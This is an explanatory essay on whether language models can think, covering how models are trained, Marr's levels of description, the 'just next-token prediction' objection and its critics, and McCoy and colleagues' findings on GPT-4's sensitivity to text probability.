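# Judging Human and Machine Minds by the Same Standards

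## What does it mean to judge people and machines by one standard?

Philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists disagree about whether artificial intelligence systems can reason, understand or know anything. Much of the argument now concerns language models, the neural networks behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. A language model takes in text and assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text. Many people conclude from this description that language models cannot be thinking, because they "just predict the next word". Others reply that people also make mistakes and repeat things they have heard, yet nobody concludes that people do not think. The disagreement is partly about whether a fact that counts as evidence against thought in a machine also counts against thought in a person, and if not, why not.

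### How a language model is trained

A language model reads and writes tokens, which Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, define as words or parts of words. The word "strawberry" may reach a model as "str", "aw" and "berry". Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, use this example to explain that models have had trouble counting the r's in the word because they have no direct access to its letters.

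A model's output is a list of probabilities for the next token. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) illustrates this with the opening "So long and thanks for", where "all" has a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. To produce text, a program picks one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the end, and runs the model again on the longer text.

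The parameters of a new model (the adjustable numbers inside the network) start out random, so its first predictions are useless. Developers improve them in stages, beginning with pretraining. They run the model over an enormous body of text, often trillions of tokens according to van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*. At every position they compare the model's probabilities with the token that actually comes next. Nobody has to label the data, since the text itself supplies the right answer. The measure of error is called the loss:

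loss = −ln p(actual next token)

Here p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, and ln is the natural logarithm. Suppose the model has read all of "The square root of 4 is 2" except the last token. If it gives "2" a probability of 0.8, the loss is −ln 0.8, or about 0.22. If it gives "2" a probability of 0.1, the loss is about 2.30, roughly ten times as large. A probability of 1 makes the loss zero, and the loss grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. The loss at that position doesn't depend on how the model spread the rest of its probability over the wrong tokens.

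Developers average the loss over many positions, adjust all the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the average, and repeat this a very large number of times. The loss formula doesn't specify how the network should arrive at its probabilities, so any internal procedure that gives high probability to the right tokens will lower the loss.

Pretraining produces a model that continues text but is not yet a helpful assistant. Developers usually begin post-training with examples of instructions paired with good responses, using the same next-token loss. In preference tuning, which comes next, people, or sometimes another model, choose the better of two responses, and training makes responses of the preferred kind more likely. For mathematics and programming, developers can also reward the model when an automatic check confirms that its answer is correct. With preferences and checkable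 rewards, the training signal depends on how good the response is rather than on whether each token matches an existing text. So "trained to predict the next token" fully describes pretraining but only partly describes post-training, although the finished model still writes one token at a time.

### Levels of description

A system can have several true descriptions at once. The neuroscientist David Marr made this point about vision. In *Vision* (1982), he distinguished three levels of description, using a cash register as one illustration, and his scheme has become a standard tool in cognitive science.

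At the computational level, we ask what problem the register solves and why its solution is the right one. The register adds prices, and addition is the right operation partly because shoppers expect the same total whatever order their items are rung up in. At the algorithmic level, we ask how the register represents the numbers and what steps it takes, such as adding decimal digits from the right and carrying. At the implementation level, we ask which physical parts carry out those steps, such as toothed wheels in an old register or transistors in a new one.

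The old register works by turning wheels, but that gives us no reason to doubt that it adds. Marr made a similar point about flight, which he said nobody could understand by studying only feathers. Bechtel and Shagrir (2015), in *The non-redundant contributions of Marr's three levels of analysis*, argue that all three levels are needed because each gives a different perspective on the same mechanism.

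Ku and colleagues apply the scheme to language models. They put the training objective at the computational level, the representations and procedures the network has learned at the algorithmic level, and the artificial neurons and their connections at the implementation level. The same three levels describe a person adding up a restaurant bill, who does arithmetic by carrying digits while neurons fire in the brain.

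### Capacity, competence and performance

A capacity is something a system can do across a range of cases, such as add, reason by analogy or track what other people believe. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, imagine a model that relies on a giant table of memorised sums. It would have no competence at addition, because it could not solve any sum missing from the table. A network that had learned a general procedure would be competent, even if people add differently.

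Experimenters can't observe a capacity directly, so they have to infer it from test scores. In 1965, the linguist Noam Chomsky gave psychologists terms for this gap when he distinguished competence from performance. Writers often explain competence as a system's internal knowledge and performance as its observable behaviour, but a sceptic can object that machines don't have competence in this sense because only people know things. Millière and Rathkopf therefore define the terms more neutrally. Performance is how closely a system's behaviour aligns with some normative standard of success on a task, and competence is the system's computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions.

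Performance does not always match competence. A student may do well by cheating or fail out of anxiety despite knowing the material. Anxiety is an example of an auxiliary factor, meaning anything outside the capacity being tested that raises or lowers the score. Psychologists who study people allow for scores that overstate competence and scores that understate it. Millière and Rathkopf observe that when researchers apply the distinction to language models, they nearly always warn that a good score may not reflect competence, rather than that a bad score may hide it.

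The definition's weakness is the phrase "ideal conditions". Someone could blame every failure on the conditions, and then no result would count against the machine. A claim of hidden competence is useful only if it specifies the conditions under which the system would succeed, so that others can test it under those conditions.

### The consistency standard

Under the consistency standard, anyone who gives a reason for saying that machines have or lack a capacity must apply the same reason to people, unless they can show a relevant difference.

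Suppose a critic says that a model does not understand arithmetic because it gets long sums wrong. People get long sums wrong too, so the critic has to accept that people do not understand arithmetic either, give up the argument, or find a difference between the two cases. The difference might be that people notice and correct their slips when they check their work, while the model does not. That would be a good reply if it were true. The same standard applies to enthusiasts. Someone who treats a model's high exam score as proof that it understands law would have to accept the same proof from a candidate who had seen the questions in advance, or else find out whether the model had seen them.

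A difference between people and machines is relevant only if it bears on the capacity in question. Machines run on silicon, but it is hard to see what that has to do with the ability to add. Millière and Rathkopf point out that if we included the physical material in the definition of a competence, no silicon computer could have any human competence by definition, and there would be nothing to investigate.

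Judging people and machines by one standard only rules out treating them differently without explaining why. The standard can still lead to different verdicts, just as a court can apply one law to two defendants, convicting one and acquitting the other. Using it doesn't imply that people and machines are alike, or that machines have minds.

The idea goes back at least to the mathematician Alan Turing, who proposed in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) to replace the question "Can machines think?" with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a hidden person and a hidden machine, and tries to work out which is which. The messages are typed so that irrelevant differences don't affect the interrogator's judgment. Turing did not want "to penalise the machine for its inability to shine in beauty competitions", or to penalise a man for losing a race against an aeroplane.

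Turing argued for equal treatment in a reply to the surgeon Geoffrey Jefferson, who had said that no machine could equal a brain until it wrote a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it had felt. Turing answered that, taken to the extreme, this view would mean that the only way to be sure a machine thinks is to be the machine. By the same reasoning, the only way to know that another man thinks is to be that man. In practice, people instead adopt what Turing called "the polite convention that everyone thinks", and they ask questions to find out whether a student has understood something or merely learnt it by rote.

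The game is not quite even-handed, as Turing knew. A man who tried to pass for a machine would be given away at once by his slow and inaccurate arithmetic. A machine might also lose, even if it could think, because its thinking was very different from a man's. Turing called this objection "a very strong one", and answered only that it need not trouble us if a machine does manage to play well. In one of his sample exchanges, the witness takes about 30 seconds to add 34957 to 70764 and answers 105621, which is 100 too low. Turing explains that a machine built for the game would make arithmetical mistakes on purpose. The game therefore tests whether a machine resembles a person, which is a stricter demand than equal treatment. Failing it might show very little about whether a machine thinks, although passing would be real evidence that it does.

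In *The Turing Test Is Not A Trick*, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad (1992) later spelled out the reasoning that he thought Turing had left implicit. He asks us to imagine a lifelong pen-pal. We would not need to meet this person to conclude that he had a mind. If a machine could write the same letters for just as long, Harnad argues, it would be arbitrary to deny that it had a mind merely because it is a machine. He bases this on the problem of other minds. None of us can observe any mind except our own, so we judge other people by what they do, and machines should not face a harder test. Grzankowski and colleagues take the same lesson from Turing and Harnad and extend it to animals, but they treat the conclusion as a default that further evidence could overturn.

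Harnad had reservations about the pen-pal test because people can do much more than write letters. A machine that could only correspond could not tell you the colour of a flower you had enclosed with your letter. He preferred a "Total Turing Test", which would also require everything people can do with their bodies in the physical world. His argument applies only to a machine that nobody could distinguish from a person over a lifetime. Current language models have a mixture of strengths and weaknesses that no person has, so judging each capacity separately is more useful than giving a single verdict on the whole mind. For each capacity, we can ask whether the grounds for the judgement would also hold for a person.

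### Two opposite errors

People can make two opposite mistakes when they compare themselves with machines. One is anthropomorphism, which is attributing human traits to a system without enough evidence. This is easy to do with anything that produces language. Jurafsky and Martin describe ELIZA, a simple 1960s program that imitated a psychotherapist. Some users became so involved that they asked its inventor, Joseph Weizenbaum, to leave the room while they typed.

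Anthropocentric bias, the opposite error, means applying human standards to a system without justification, or dismissing a capacity because it differs from the human form. An example would be denying that a network can add purely because it doesn't carry digits as schoolchildren do. Millière and Rathkopf suspect that the bias often comes from a reasonable wish to limit anthropomorphism. They doubt that entrenching one bias is a good way to fight another, and quote the philosopher Elliot Sober's remark that "the only prophylactic we need is empiricism".

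Researchers on animal minds have had this argument for well over a century. In 1894 the psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan proposed the rule now known as Morgan's canon, which says that an action should not be explained by a higher mental faculty if a lower one is enough to explain it. His dog, for example, could open a gate by lifting the latch, which looks like insight, but it had developed the habit after once happening to lift the latch with its head.

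Morgan warned that "the simplicity of an explanation is no necessary criterion of its truth", although many scientists read his canon as a preference for simple explanations. Simplicity can also be measured in different ways. The hypothesis that needs the fewest evolutionary changes may credit an animal with more mental processes, as *Morgan's canon* in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science (OECS) explains. In 1903 Morgan added that the canon "by no means excludes" higher processes where there is independent evidence for them (quoted in New World Encyclopedia's *C. Lloyd Morgan*). The philosopher Fitzpatrick would replace the canon with a principle he calls Evidentialism.

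The primatologist Frans de Waal thought that his colleagues had guarded so carefully against reading human traits into animals that they overlooked traits animals really share with people. In *Are we in anthropodenial?* (de Waal, 1997), he coined the word "anthropodenial" for blindness to the humanlike characteristics of animals, or to the animal-like characteristics of people. He accepted that some humanlike readings of animals are wrong. A grinning rhesus monkey may look delighted, but primatologists know from long observation that the grin signals submission. He objected to a double standard, and argued that scientists who refuse to speak of intentions and feelings in animals should also refuse to speak of them in people, which hardly any do.

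De Waal's main example is Binti Jua, a gorilla at Chicago's Brookfield Zoo. When a three-year-old boy fell about six metres into the primate exhibit, she picked him up, cradled him and carried him to a doorway. Some scientists cautioned that this might not have been kindness. They pointed out that people had raised her and taught her parental skills with a stuffed animal, so her maternal instinct may have been confused. De Waal compared her to a man who rescues a dog hit by a car. The man may have grown up around a kennel and been praised for being kind to animals, but we would still call the rescue an act of caring.

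De Waal's argument for animal minds does not apply to machines, because it rests on common descent. He reasoned that if two closely related species act the same way, the mental processes behind their actions are probably the same too. A language model shares no ancestor with us, and de Waal wrote that animals are "far more like our relatives than like machines". But his objection to the double standard does not depend on ancestry. Binti's critics held her upbringing against her when they would have ignored a similar upbringing in a man. Anyone who holds a language model's training against it needs to explain why a person's education does not count against them too.

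## Does "it only predicts the next token" show that a model does not think?

People who hold a language model's training against it usually say that it "only predicts the next token". Experts say nearly the same thing without meaning it as a criticism. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), a guide for mathematicians, defines a language model as "a machine that predicts the next token". The description is accurate as far as it goes, but people dispute whether it shows that a model can't reason, understand or know anything.

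### What careful sceptics argue

In *Talking About Large Language Models*, Shanahan (2022) imagines prompting a language model with "The first person to walk on the Moon was" and getting the answer "Neil Armstrong". He argues that although we seem to be asking who first walked on the Moon, we are really asking which words are most likely to follow that sequence, given the vast body of text that people have written. He considers the objection that a model which solves unfamiliar reasoning problems must be doing more than predicting tokens, and replies that predicting tokens is what it does, as a matter of "engineering fact".

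Shanahan then distinguishes knowing about words from knowing about the world. A model may have learned that "Burundi" is likely to follow "The country to the south of Rwanda is", but that is not the same as knowing that Burundi is south of Rwanda. He compares this to knowing that "little" usually follows "Twinkle, twinkle", which is knowledge only about words, since "twinkle twinkle little" doesn't state a fact.

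With its premises spelled out, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. A language model computes which tokens are likely to follow a text, and does nothing else.
2. Knowing which words are likely to come next is different from knowing the fact that those words state.
3. A system can have beliefs about the world only if it can check them against the world and change them.
4. A language model on its own has access to nothing except text.
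5. Therefore a language model on its own has no beliefs about the world and knows nothing about it.

The first premise is the engineering fact, but the argument depends mostly on the third and fourth. A machine that predicted tokens and could also check what it had written might well satisfy the third premise. Shanahan also does not say that models can't reason. He finds that question harder because a rule of logic holds whatever its premises are about, so a reasoner can apply it without access to the world.

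Shanahan (2024), in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, denies having meant that a chatbot is "just" a next-token predictor and therefore cannot have beliefs, as many readers had thought. He says he was asking when the word "belief" is appropriate, and he describes a scale of systems for which it becomes gradually more appropriate. At the bottom is the bare model, which does nothing until somebody builds it into a larger program. Above it are the simple chatbot, the model that also takes in images, the model that can fetch web pages or run code, and finally the model that controls a robot. A simple chatbot cannot go and see whether a pot is full of water, so Shanahan would not say it has beliefs in the full sense of the word.

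*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) argues instead from how a language model is trained. When people talk, they rely on common ground, and each keeps track of what the other believes and intends. Readers do something similar even with an author they know nothing about. A language model, however, learns from text alone, and its training data "never included sharing thoughts with a listener". The paper concludes that the model's output is not grounded in communicative intent, a model of the world or a model of the reader's mind, and that any sense we find in the text comes from us. It calls such a system a "stochastic parrot" because the system stitches words together according to probabilities, without reference to meaning.

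They also anticipate the reply that developers can steer a model towards a chosen topic or style. They say that steering is not communicative intent, and that one way to tell the two apart is to ask whether the system, or the organisation running it, is accountable for the truth of what it produces. In an interview with El País, *Emily Bender y Alex Hanna* (2026), Bender still maintained that language models manipulate only the form of language.

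### One phrase, three claims

"It only predicts the next token" can be a claim about how developers trained the model, about what the model outputs, or about what happens inside it. These claims need different evidence.

The phrase "it only predicts the next token" accurately describes pretraining but leaves out much of post-training. It also describes how any model that writes one token at a time produces output, but this is little evidence about whether the model thinks. People also speak one word at a time, and nobody concludes from this that they don't know how their sentences will end.

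The output claim also leaves out whatever surrounds the model. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, accepts that current models are next-token predictors but denies that this fully describes the products built on them. A product can treat some of the model's tokens as commands, such as a database query, and feed the results back in as new text. Lin's example is GeneGPT, which connects a language model that still only predicts tokens to online genetics databases. GeneGPT scored 0.83 on a genomics test on which models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44.

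Taken as a claim about the model's inner workings, the phrase suggests that the model arrives at its probabilities in some shallow way, perhaps by noting which words tend to follow which. Only this claim bears on thought, and the other two don't establish it. *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (Alexander, 2026) gives an example from researchers at the AI company Anthropic, who studied how its model Claude predicts where a line of text will break. A line break is a token, so this is next-token prediction. The researchers found that Claude represents quantities such as the number of characters already in the line as positions on spiral curves in a six-dimensional space, and that it compares them by rotating the curves. Counting characters isn't much of a thought, and a typewriter does something similar when it rings a bell near the margin, but nobody could have worked out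 Claude's method from the phrase "next-token prediction".

### The missing premise

In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2024) call the step from "it predicts tokens" to "it doesn't think" the Redescription Fallacy. A critic commits it by arguing that a system cannot have some cognitive capacity simply because we can describe its operations in less abstract and less flattering terms. By that reasoning, a piano could not produce harmony, because it is a collection of hammers striking strings, and a brain could not produce thought, because it is a collection of firing neurons.

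It is a fallacy to conclude that a model does not reason just because it predicts tokens. The conclusion follows only with a further premise, that nothing which predicts tokens can reason. Millière and Buckner say that such arguments are valid only when they come with evidence that this kind of system inherently cannot have the capacity in question. Such evidence is hard to find for reasoning, because some texts contain proofs, and one way to predict the last line of a proof is to work it out.

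Some unflattering descriptions of a machine do count against the claim that it thinks. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine, now usually called Blockhead, whose designers had stored a suitable reply to everything a judge might say. It would converse as well as a person, yet Millière and Buckner report a consensus among philosophers that it would not be intelligent. Many philosophers would therefore agree with Bender and Inie's *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'* (2026) that even flawless performance of a task does not make a system intelligent.

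But "it looks up a stored answer" counts against the claim that Blockhead thinks because it describes how Blockhead gets its answers. "It predicts the next token" describes only the kind of answer a model gives, which the model could have either looked up or worked out. Millière and Buckner suggest starting from the assumption that a language model is a Blockhead and then seeing whether the evidence refutes it. They think the evidence must come from the behaviour and inner workings of trained models, since general facts about architecture, objective and data are often not enough.

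In *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025) similarly criticize arguments that dismiss a model as "just" something simple without saying which capacity it lacks or why, such as "it's just a next-token predictor" or "it's just a machine". They call this "Justaism" (just-a-ism), a name borrowed from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson.

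The most extreme form of the second version defines thinking as something only humans can do. Hussain and colleagues grant that this is logically valid but consider it unproductive. A milder form allows that machines might think but sets a very high bar, to guard against anthropomorphism. Hussain and colleagues answer that people are also prone to anthropocentric bias, so a critic should say exactly which capacity is at issue and what would count as evidence of it.

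They do not object to research that documents particular weaknesses in models, or to criticism based on a developed theory, including an earlier paper in which Bender and Alexander Koller distinguish linguistic form from meaning. They also do not argue that language models think.

### Evolution had a simple objective too

Hussain and colleagues answer the first version of Justaism with a deliberately silly comparison. The same reasoning, they say, would make people "just next-child producers", because evolution favoured whatever helped our ancestors leave descendants. Alexander makes the same comparison with the phrase "survival-and-reproduction machines". A student working on a maths problem is doing maths, not working out how to have children, even though her brain exists because brains like it helped her ancestors reproduce. People can even use such brains to choose celibacy, as monks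 do.

If a simple objective could only produce a simple system, evolution could not have produced people who think. So anyone who believes that people think has to give up that rule, or find a difference between evolution and pretraining that explains why only evolution can produce thinkers.

There are several candidates for such a difference. Alexander admits that his analogy mixes up two stages. Evolution shaped the brain's learning methods over many generations, so it is more like the company that designs a model. Pretraining is closer to the learning each brain does during its own lifetime, which on one theory is also largely prediction. Hussain and colleagues add that our ancestors' environment may have been richer than internet text, and that features such as competition for resources may have pushed animals towards goals that favour thinking.

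The two objectives also differ in how they penalise error. An animal that is wrong about where the tiger is may die. In pretraining, a model lowers its loss by giving high probability to what the writer wrote, even when the writer was wrong. This gives sceptics a reason to treat the two objectives differently, especially on questions about knowledge. It doesn't show that a model can't represent what is true, since knowing the truth often helps in predicting what people will write.

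The comparison also can't show that language models think. Evolution produced people, but the same pressure to reproduce also produced oak trees and bacteria. We believe that people think because of other evidence, and we'd need other evidence about models too. Hussain and colleagues offer one reason to expect such evidence. People wrote most of the training text with aims in mind, so a model that represented those aims could make better predictions. But they say that how far next-token prediction allows or prevents cognition still needs further research.

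### Where should a reduction stop?

Another reply challenges the choice of tokens as the right level of description. *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (Grzankowski, Downes and Forber, 2024) points out that a sceptic could choose a lower level and say that the model is "just a number cruncher" and has nothing to do with words, because it contains only arrays of numbers and arithmetic. Hardly anyone says this. Grzankowski, Downes and Forber think this is because developers adjusted the arithmetic according to how well it predicted tokens, which made token prediction the arithmetic's purpose.

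They then argue that what a thing is for can change. Play-Doh began as a wallpaper cleaner, but it became a toy after children started playing with it and the manufacturer began selling it as one and altered it to make it better for play, for instance by adding colours. WD-40 began as a product for driving water off machine parts. Many people use it as a lubricant, but the authors say it is still "just a water displacer" because they know of no good evidence that the company has changed the basic formula to make it lubricate better. Language models resemble Play-Doh in this respect. Developers start with a token predictor and then adjust it until it answers questions and gives advice well, so answering questions has become part of what it is for.

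This is a good argument about function, but what a thing is for is different from what it can do. A broken calculator is for adding but cannot add. The authors say that WD-40 is good at lubricating, although on their view it isn't a lubricant. Their example shows that a thing can be "just" one thing by function and still do something else well. This answers the sceptic better than the argument that a model's function changes, because it would hold even for a model that had only been pretrained.

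Grzankowski, Downes and Forber draw their second argument, which is about explanation, from biology. In the 1960s and 1970s George Williams and Richard Dawkins popularised the gene's-eye view of evolution, on which natural selection acts only on genes. Grzankowski, Downes and Forber think this view leaves out too much, because it ignores selection on whole genomes. Some "selfish" genetic elements make many copies of themselves and disrupt the genome that carries them. To understand such a case, biologists have to follow both selection on the element, which favours copying, and selection on the whole genome, which favours keeping the genome in working order.

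They see the same mistake in treating token prediction as a complete explanation of what a model does. Developers might train one model to answer questions about baseball and another to give advice on baking. The first can answer questions about who pitched no-hitters in the 1970s but not about how to whisk an egg. Both models predict the next token, so that fact can't explain the difference. They say that to explain it, we need to describe the network of associations among tokens that each model has learned.

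A sceptic can accept all this. The baseball model is good at baseball because it learned from baseball text, and that explanation doesn't mention thought. The argument shows that we need some description above the level of single tokens, but not that the description has to use words like "reasoning" or "belief". The paper doesn't claim that it does, and it leaves aside whether models are sensitive to meaning.

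### What post-training changes

Defenders of language models often reply that the phrase is out of date, because developers no longer train models only to predict text. Hussain and colleagues make this point but add that pretraining still used the vast majority of the data and computing power when they wrote.

Post-training, which includes instruction tuning and preference tuning, alters the same parameters that hold the model's knowledge and skills. Lin criticises the common picture of it as a removable layer of good manners on top of a neutral core. Some products also have separate filters. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 avoids certain political topics partly because of its parameters and partly because filters in the official app interrupt its answers. Removing the filters would leave in place the avoidance that comes from the parameters.

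Shanahan nevertheless thought preference tuning changed his account "not so much". He invents a politician called Boris Frump, whom half the public loves and the other half hates. Before tuning, a model might complete "Boris Frump is a" with lavish praise or a crude insult. After tuning, it might write "a well-known politician". On Shanahan's account, we are still asking the tuned model which words are likely to come next, but only among those that users and raters would approve of.

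Shanahan supports this with a thought experiment about training a model from nothing, using only human approval. At first the raters would see random tokens, but they would favour the occasional fragment such as "the cat". With an astronomical number of raters and geological amounts of time, the model would end up with abilities like those of a conventionally trained one. He concludes that the nature of the finished model matters more than the process that made it. If he is right, neither a sceptic who points to pretraining nor a defender who points to post-training has settled whether the model thinks.

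His account fits training with rewards for correct answers less well, because those rewards don't depend on matching an existing text. With such training, the model's probabilities are less like a forecast of what somebody wrote and more like tendencies to write one thing rather than another. This makes "predicts" slightly misleading, but it doesn't mean the model thinks. A very simple program can learn to play noughts and crosses from rewards alone, by keeping a table of which moves have led to wins. A sceptic could therefore say instead that the model "only produces tokens that earned rewards", and we would still need to know how it chooses them.

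### Four ways to debunk a behaviour

A more sophisticated sceptic can argue that a model's impressive behaviour is not evidence of thinking, given where the behaviour comes from, without claiming that token predictors can never think. Grzankowski and colleagues classify such debunking arguments by their conclusion and by their basis. The conclusion is either that a mental explanation of the behaviour is superfluous, because another explanation already accounts for it, or that something rules the mental explanation out. Either conclusion can be based on how developers trained the model or on how the model works.

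| | Mental explanation superfluous | Mental explanation excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Appeal to training | A model describes feelings because its training text is full of people describing theirs, so we need not suppose that it feels anything. | Understanding comes only from a history of real communication, which a model lacks. |
| Appeal to mechanism | What look like a model's assertions are successful token predictions, so we need not suppose that it has beliefs. | A model's answers come from multiplying matrices, which involves no body, and only a system with a body can feel pain. |

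A superfluity argument must meet two conditions. The first, Competition, is that the two explanations are rivals, so that accepting one means rejecting the other. The second, Better Explanation, is that the debunking explanation is better.

A model completes "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is" with "mortal". An enthusiast says the model has made a logical inference, while a debunker says it has produced a likely next token after training on a lot of text that includes many similar arguments.

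As they stand, these explanations don't compete. Grzankowski and colleagues point out that "next-token prediction" covers many different tasks. Predicting what comes after "2 + 2 =" is an arithmetic task, and predicting the end of a syllogism is a logical one. The two explanations are also at different levels. A student who writes "mortal" in a logic exam does so because neurons fired in her brain, but we don't usually conclude from this that she made no inference. The debunker has to either draw that conclusion about the student or explain why the lower-level explanation rules out inference only in the machine.

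A stronger, more specific objection is that the model may have memorised the sentence, since this is probably the most famous syllogism in the world. Unlike next-token prediction, this explanation does compete with inference, because a model that recited the word from memory did not infer it.

That brings in the second condition. The memory explanation is simpler, since it doesn't credit the model with any ability to reason. But simplicity decides between explanations only if they are otherwise equally good, and these two make different predictions. In 2022, Shanahan published a syllogism with nonsense words: if all squirgles are splonky and Gilfred is a squirgle, then Gilfred is splonky. A tester today would have to invent new words. A model that had only memorised the sentence about Socrates should fail on the new syllogism, while a model with a general procedure should succeed. The tester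 could also try premises that don't support the tempting conclusion, such as that all squirgles are splonky and Gilfred is splonky. A model that copied only the rough shape of a syllogism might well answer that Gilfred is a squirgle.

We can't tell which of these results to expect just from knowing that the model predicts tokens. Debunkers might object that we can, because we should expect a token predictor to start failing when the wording changes. Grzankowski and colleagues reply that this prediction comes from a separate hypothesis, that the model is matching superficial patterns. Training on next-token prediction is compatible with both that hypothesis and its opposite.

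Shanahan would still be wary of a model that passed all these tests. He notes that if you show a model "brink, brank -> brunk" and then "crick, crack ->", it will write "cruck". He suspects that models solve reasoning problems with the same general ability to complete patterns, which doesn't guarantee that true premises will lead to true conclusions. We can trust a theorem prover, a program that derives results by fixed logical rules, because its steps mirror the steps of the logic. To trust a language model in the same way, he says, we'd have to look inside it and find a mechanism that also mirrors those steps.

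This is a fair reason to be cautious about reliability, but it doesn't show that completing patterns and reasoning are opposites. The syllogism's rule, that x is a B whenever all A are B and x is an A, is itself a pattern. A mechanism that completed this pattern correctly for any A, B and x would be applying the rule. We also accept that a person has reasoned without requiring a guarantee that their reasoning is always correct.

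The conditions don't defeat every superfluity argument. Grzankowski and colleagues think it plausible that the explanations do compete when a model reports conscious experience, because its training text could fully account for the report.

Exclusion arguments face a different problem. Their proponents must show both that some condition is necessary for the capacity and that the model fails to meet it. Grzankowski and colleagues doubt that Bender and her co-authors have shown the second. A model might learn to represent people's intentions because doing so helps it predict what they write, or because developers reward it for answers that people prefer. This reply doesn't establish that any model has learned to do so, but the possibility alone counts against Bender and her co-authors' claim that a language model's text could not have any grounding in a model of the reader's mind.

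Accountability for the truth may also not be necessary for real communicative intent, though they suggest that it separates such intent from steered output. A two-year-old who points and says "dog" is trying to tell us something, but we would hardly hold her accountable for its truth. Accountability therefore seems to be at best a rough guide to intent. The argument about pain has a similar weakness, because language models lack bodies but cognitive scientists still disagree about whether feeling requires one.

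### What a valid argument would have to add

A sceptic can repair the argument by naming a particular capacity, identifying a requirement for it, and showing that the model does not meet that requirement. The requirement must be one that people meet, or the argument will prove that they lack the capacity too.

Shanahan's argument about belief already has this form. The capacity is belief about the world, and the requirement is an ability to revise what one says after finding something out. People seem to meet this requirement. A historian can't visit ancient Rome to check every fact she believes about it, but she has a general ability to check and correct her beliefs, which is all that is required. A bare language model doesn't have this ability. The argument is valid, and its conclusion covers bare models and perhaps simple chatbots. The argument is less secure for a system that searches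 the web, runs code and changes its answer according to the results, and Shanahan's own scale of systems allows for this.

Bender and her co-authors also argue that using language to mean something requires a history of sharing thoughts with others. People meet this requirement too. The argument still needs a reason to think that no other history could produce the same ability. Even with that reason, it would only concern meaning and communication, and would not settle whether a model can carry out a deduction about squirgles.

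Reasoning might require a procedure that works whatever the premises are about. A sceptic would then have to show that a particular model lacks one. For example, the sceptic could find that the model completes familiar syllogisms but fails on unfamiliar ones of the same form, and rule out other causes of the failures. Evidence from inside the model that it was retrieving stored sentences would make the case much stronger. Such an argument could be right about one model but wrong about another, even if developers had trained both to predict the next token.

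## What does the training objective tell us about a trained model?

The training objective does not settle whether a model can think, but it can help us predict how the model will behave. Biologists make similar predictions from the problems an animal has to solve. Clark's nutcracker buries thousands of seeds each year and digs them up months later, so we would expect it to remember places well. It does better in tests of spatial memory than the scrub jay, a related bird that depends much less on buried food.

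McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) use this example in *Embers of Autoregression* to introduce what they call the teleological approach, from the Greek word for goal. They ask what task a system developed to do, what environment it developed in, and what its machinery can compute. For the language models of 2023, they answer that the task was next-word prediction, the environment was internet text, and the machinery was a transformer, a kind of neural network.

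Language models are trained to predict each word from the words before it, which is called "autoregression". People use these models for many other tasks, but the original task may still affect how they behave. McCoy and colleagues call these lasting effects "embers" and compare them to back pain. The mammalian body plan evolved for walking on four legs, so walking on two strains the spine.

### From the objective to a prediction

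McCoy and colleagues predicted that models would do better on common tasks than on rare ones of equal complexity. They also predicted that models would do better when the right answer was probable text and, to a lesser extent, when the question was.

We would expect a network to do better at tasks it has seen more often. The prediction about answers is more interesting, because it covers tasks with exactly one right answer, where the probability of that answer as a piece of English shouldn't matter. One such task is decoding a shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. With a shift of 1, "How" becomes "Ipx". To decode the message, you shift every letter back, which works whether or not the message makes sense.

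McCoy and colleagues derive the prediction from Bayes' rule, which for this task gives:

P(answer | message) ∝ P(message | answer) × P(answer)

The left side is the probability of an answer given the coded message. The first term on the right measures how well the message fits that answer, and the second, the prior, is how probable the answer was before seeing the message. The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". If a system had mastered the cipher, the first term would be zero for every wrong answer, so the prior would make no difference. When its grasp is imperfect, several answers remain possible, and the prior helps determine which is most probable.

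One of the coded sentences in the study contained the odd name "Annathon", which OpenAI's model GPT-4 decoded as "Annabeth". Here is how that could happen, with invented numbers. Suppose these are the only two candidates and the coded letters favour the right one by 0.95 to 0.05. Suppose also that "Annathon" has a prior of 0.01 and "Annabeth" has a prior of 0.99. The probability of "Annathon" is then

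(0.95 × 0.01) / (0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.99) ≈ 0.16

The system would probably write "Annabeth", even though the letters favour "Annathon" by 19 to 1. If the message had really said "Annabeth", equally good evidence would have given the right answer a probability of more than 0.99:

(0.95 × 0.99) / (0.95 × 0.99 + 0.05 × 0.01) ≈ 0.9995

The prior matters less as the evidence improves. "Annathon" would have a probability of about 0.99, despite its low prior, if the letters favoured it by 0.9999 to 0.0001. The objective therefore gives us a reason to expect errors to lean towards probable text, but we can't predict the number of errors from it, because that depends on how well the model has learned the cipher.

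McCoy and colleagues analyze models at Marr's computational level. They don't claim that a model multiplies a prior by anything, and a network could show the same bias without carrying out this calculation.

### What the tests found

McCoy and colleagues tested the June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven tasks, including reversing lists of words, counting letters, forming acronyms and multiplying three-digit numbers.

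To vary the probability of the text, they took 100 sentences from a news site and used another language model to swap some of the words for unlikely ones of the same length. They then shuffled the words to make the sentences even less probable. "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" became "Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?" and finally "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?"

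GPT-4's results fitted all three predictions:

| Task | What varied | Accuracy in the more probable case | Accuracy in the less probable case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoding a shift cipher | Probability of the answer | 51% | 13% |
| Reversing a list of words | Probability of the answer | 97% | 53% |
| Translating into Pig Latin | Common or rare version of the task | 42% | 23% |
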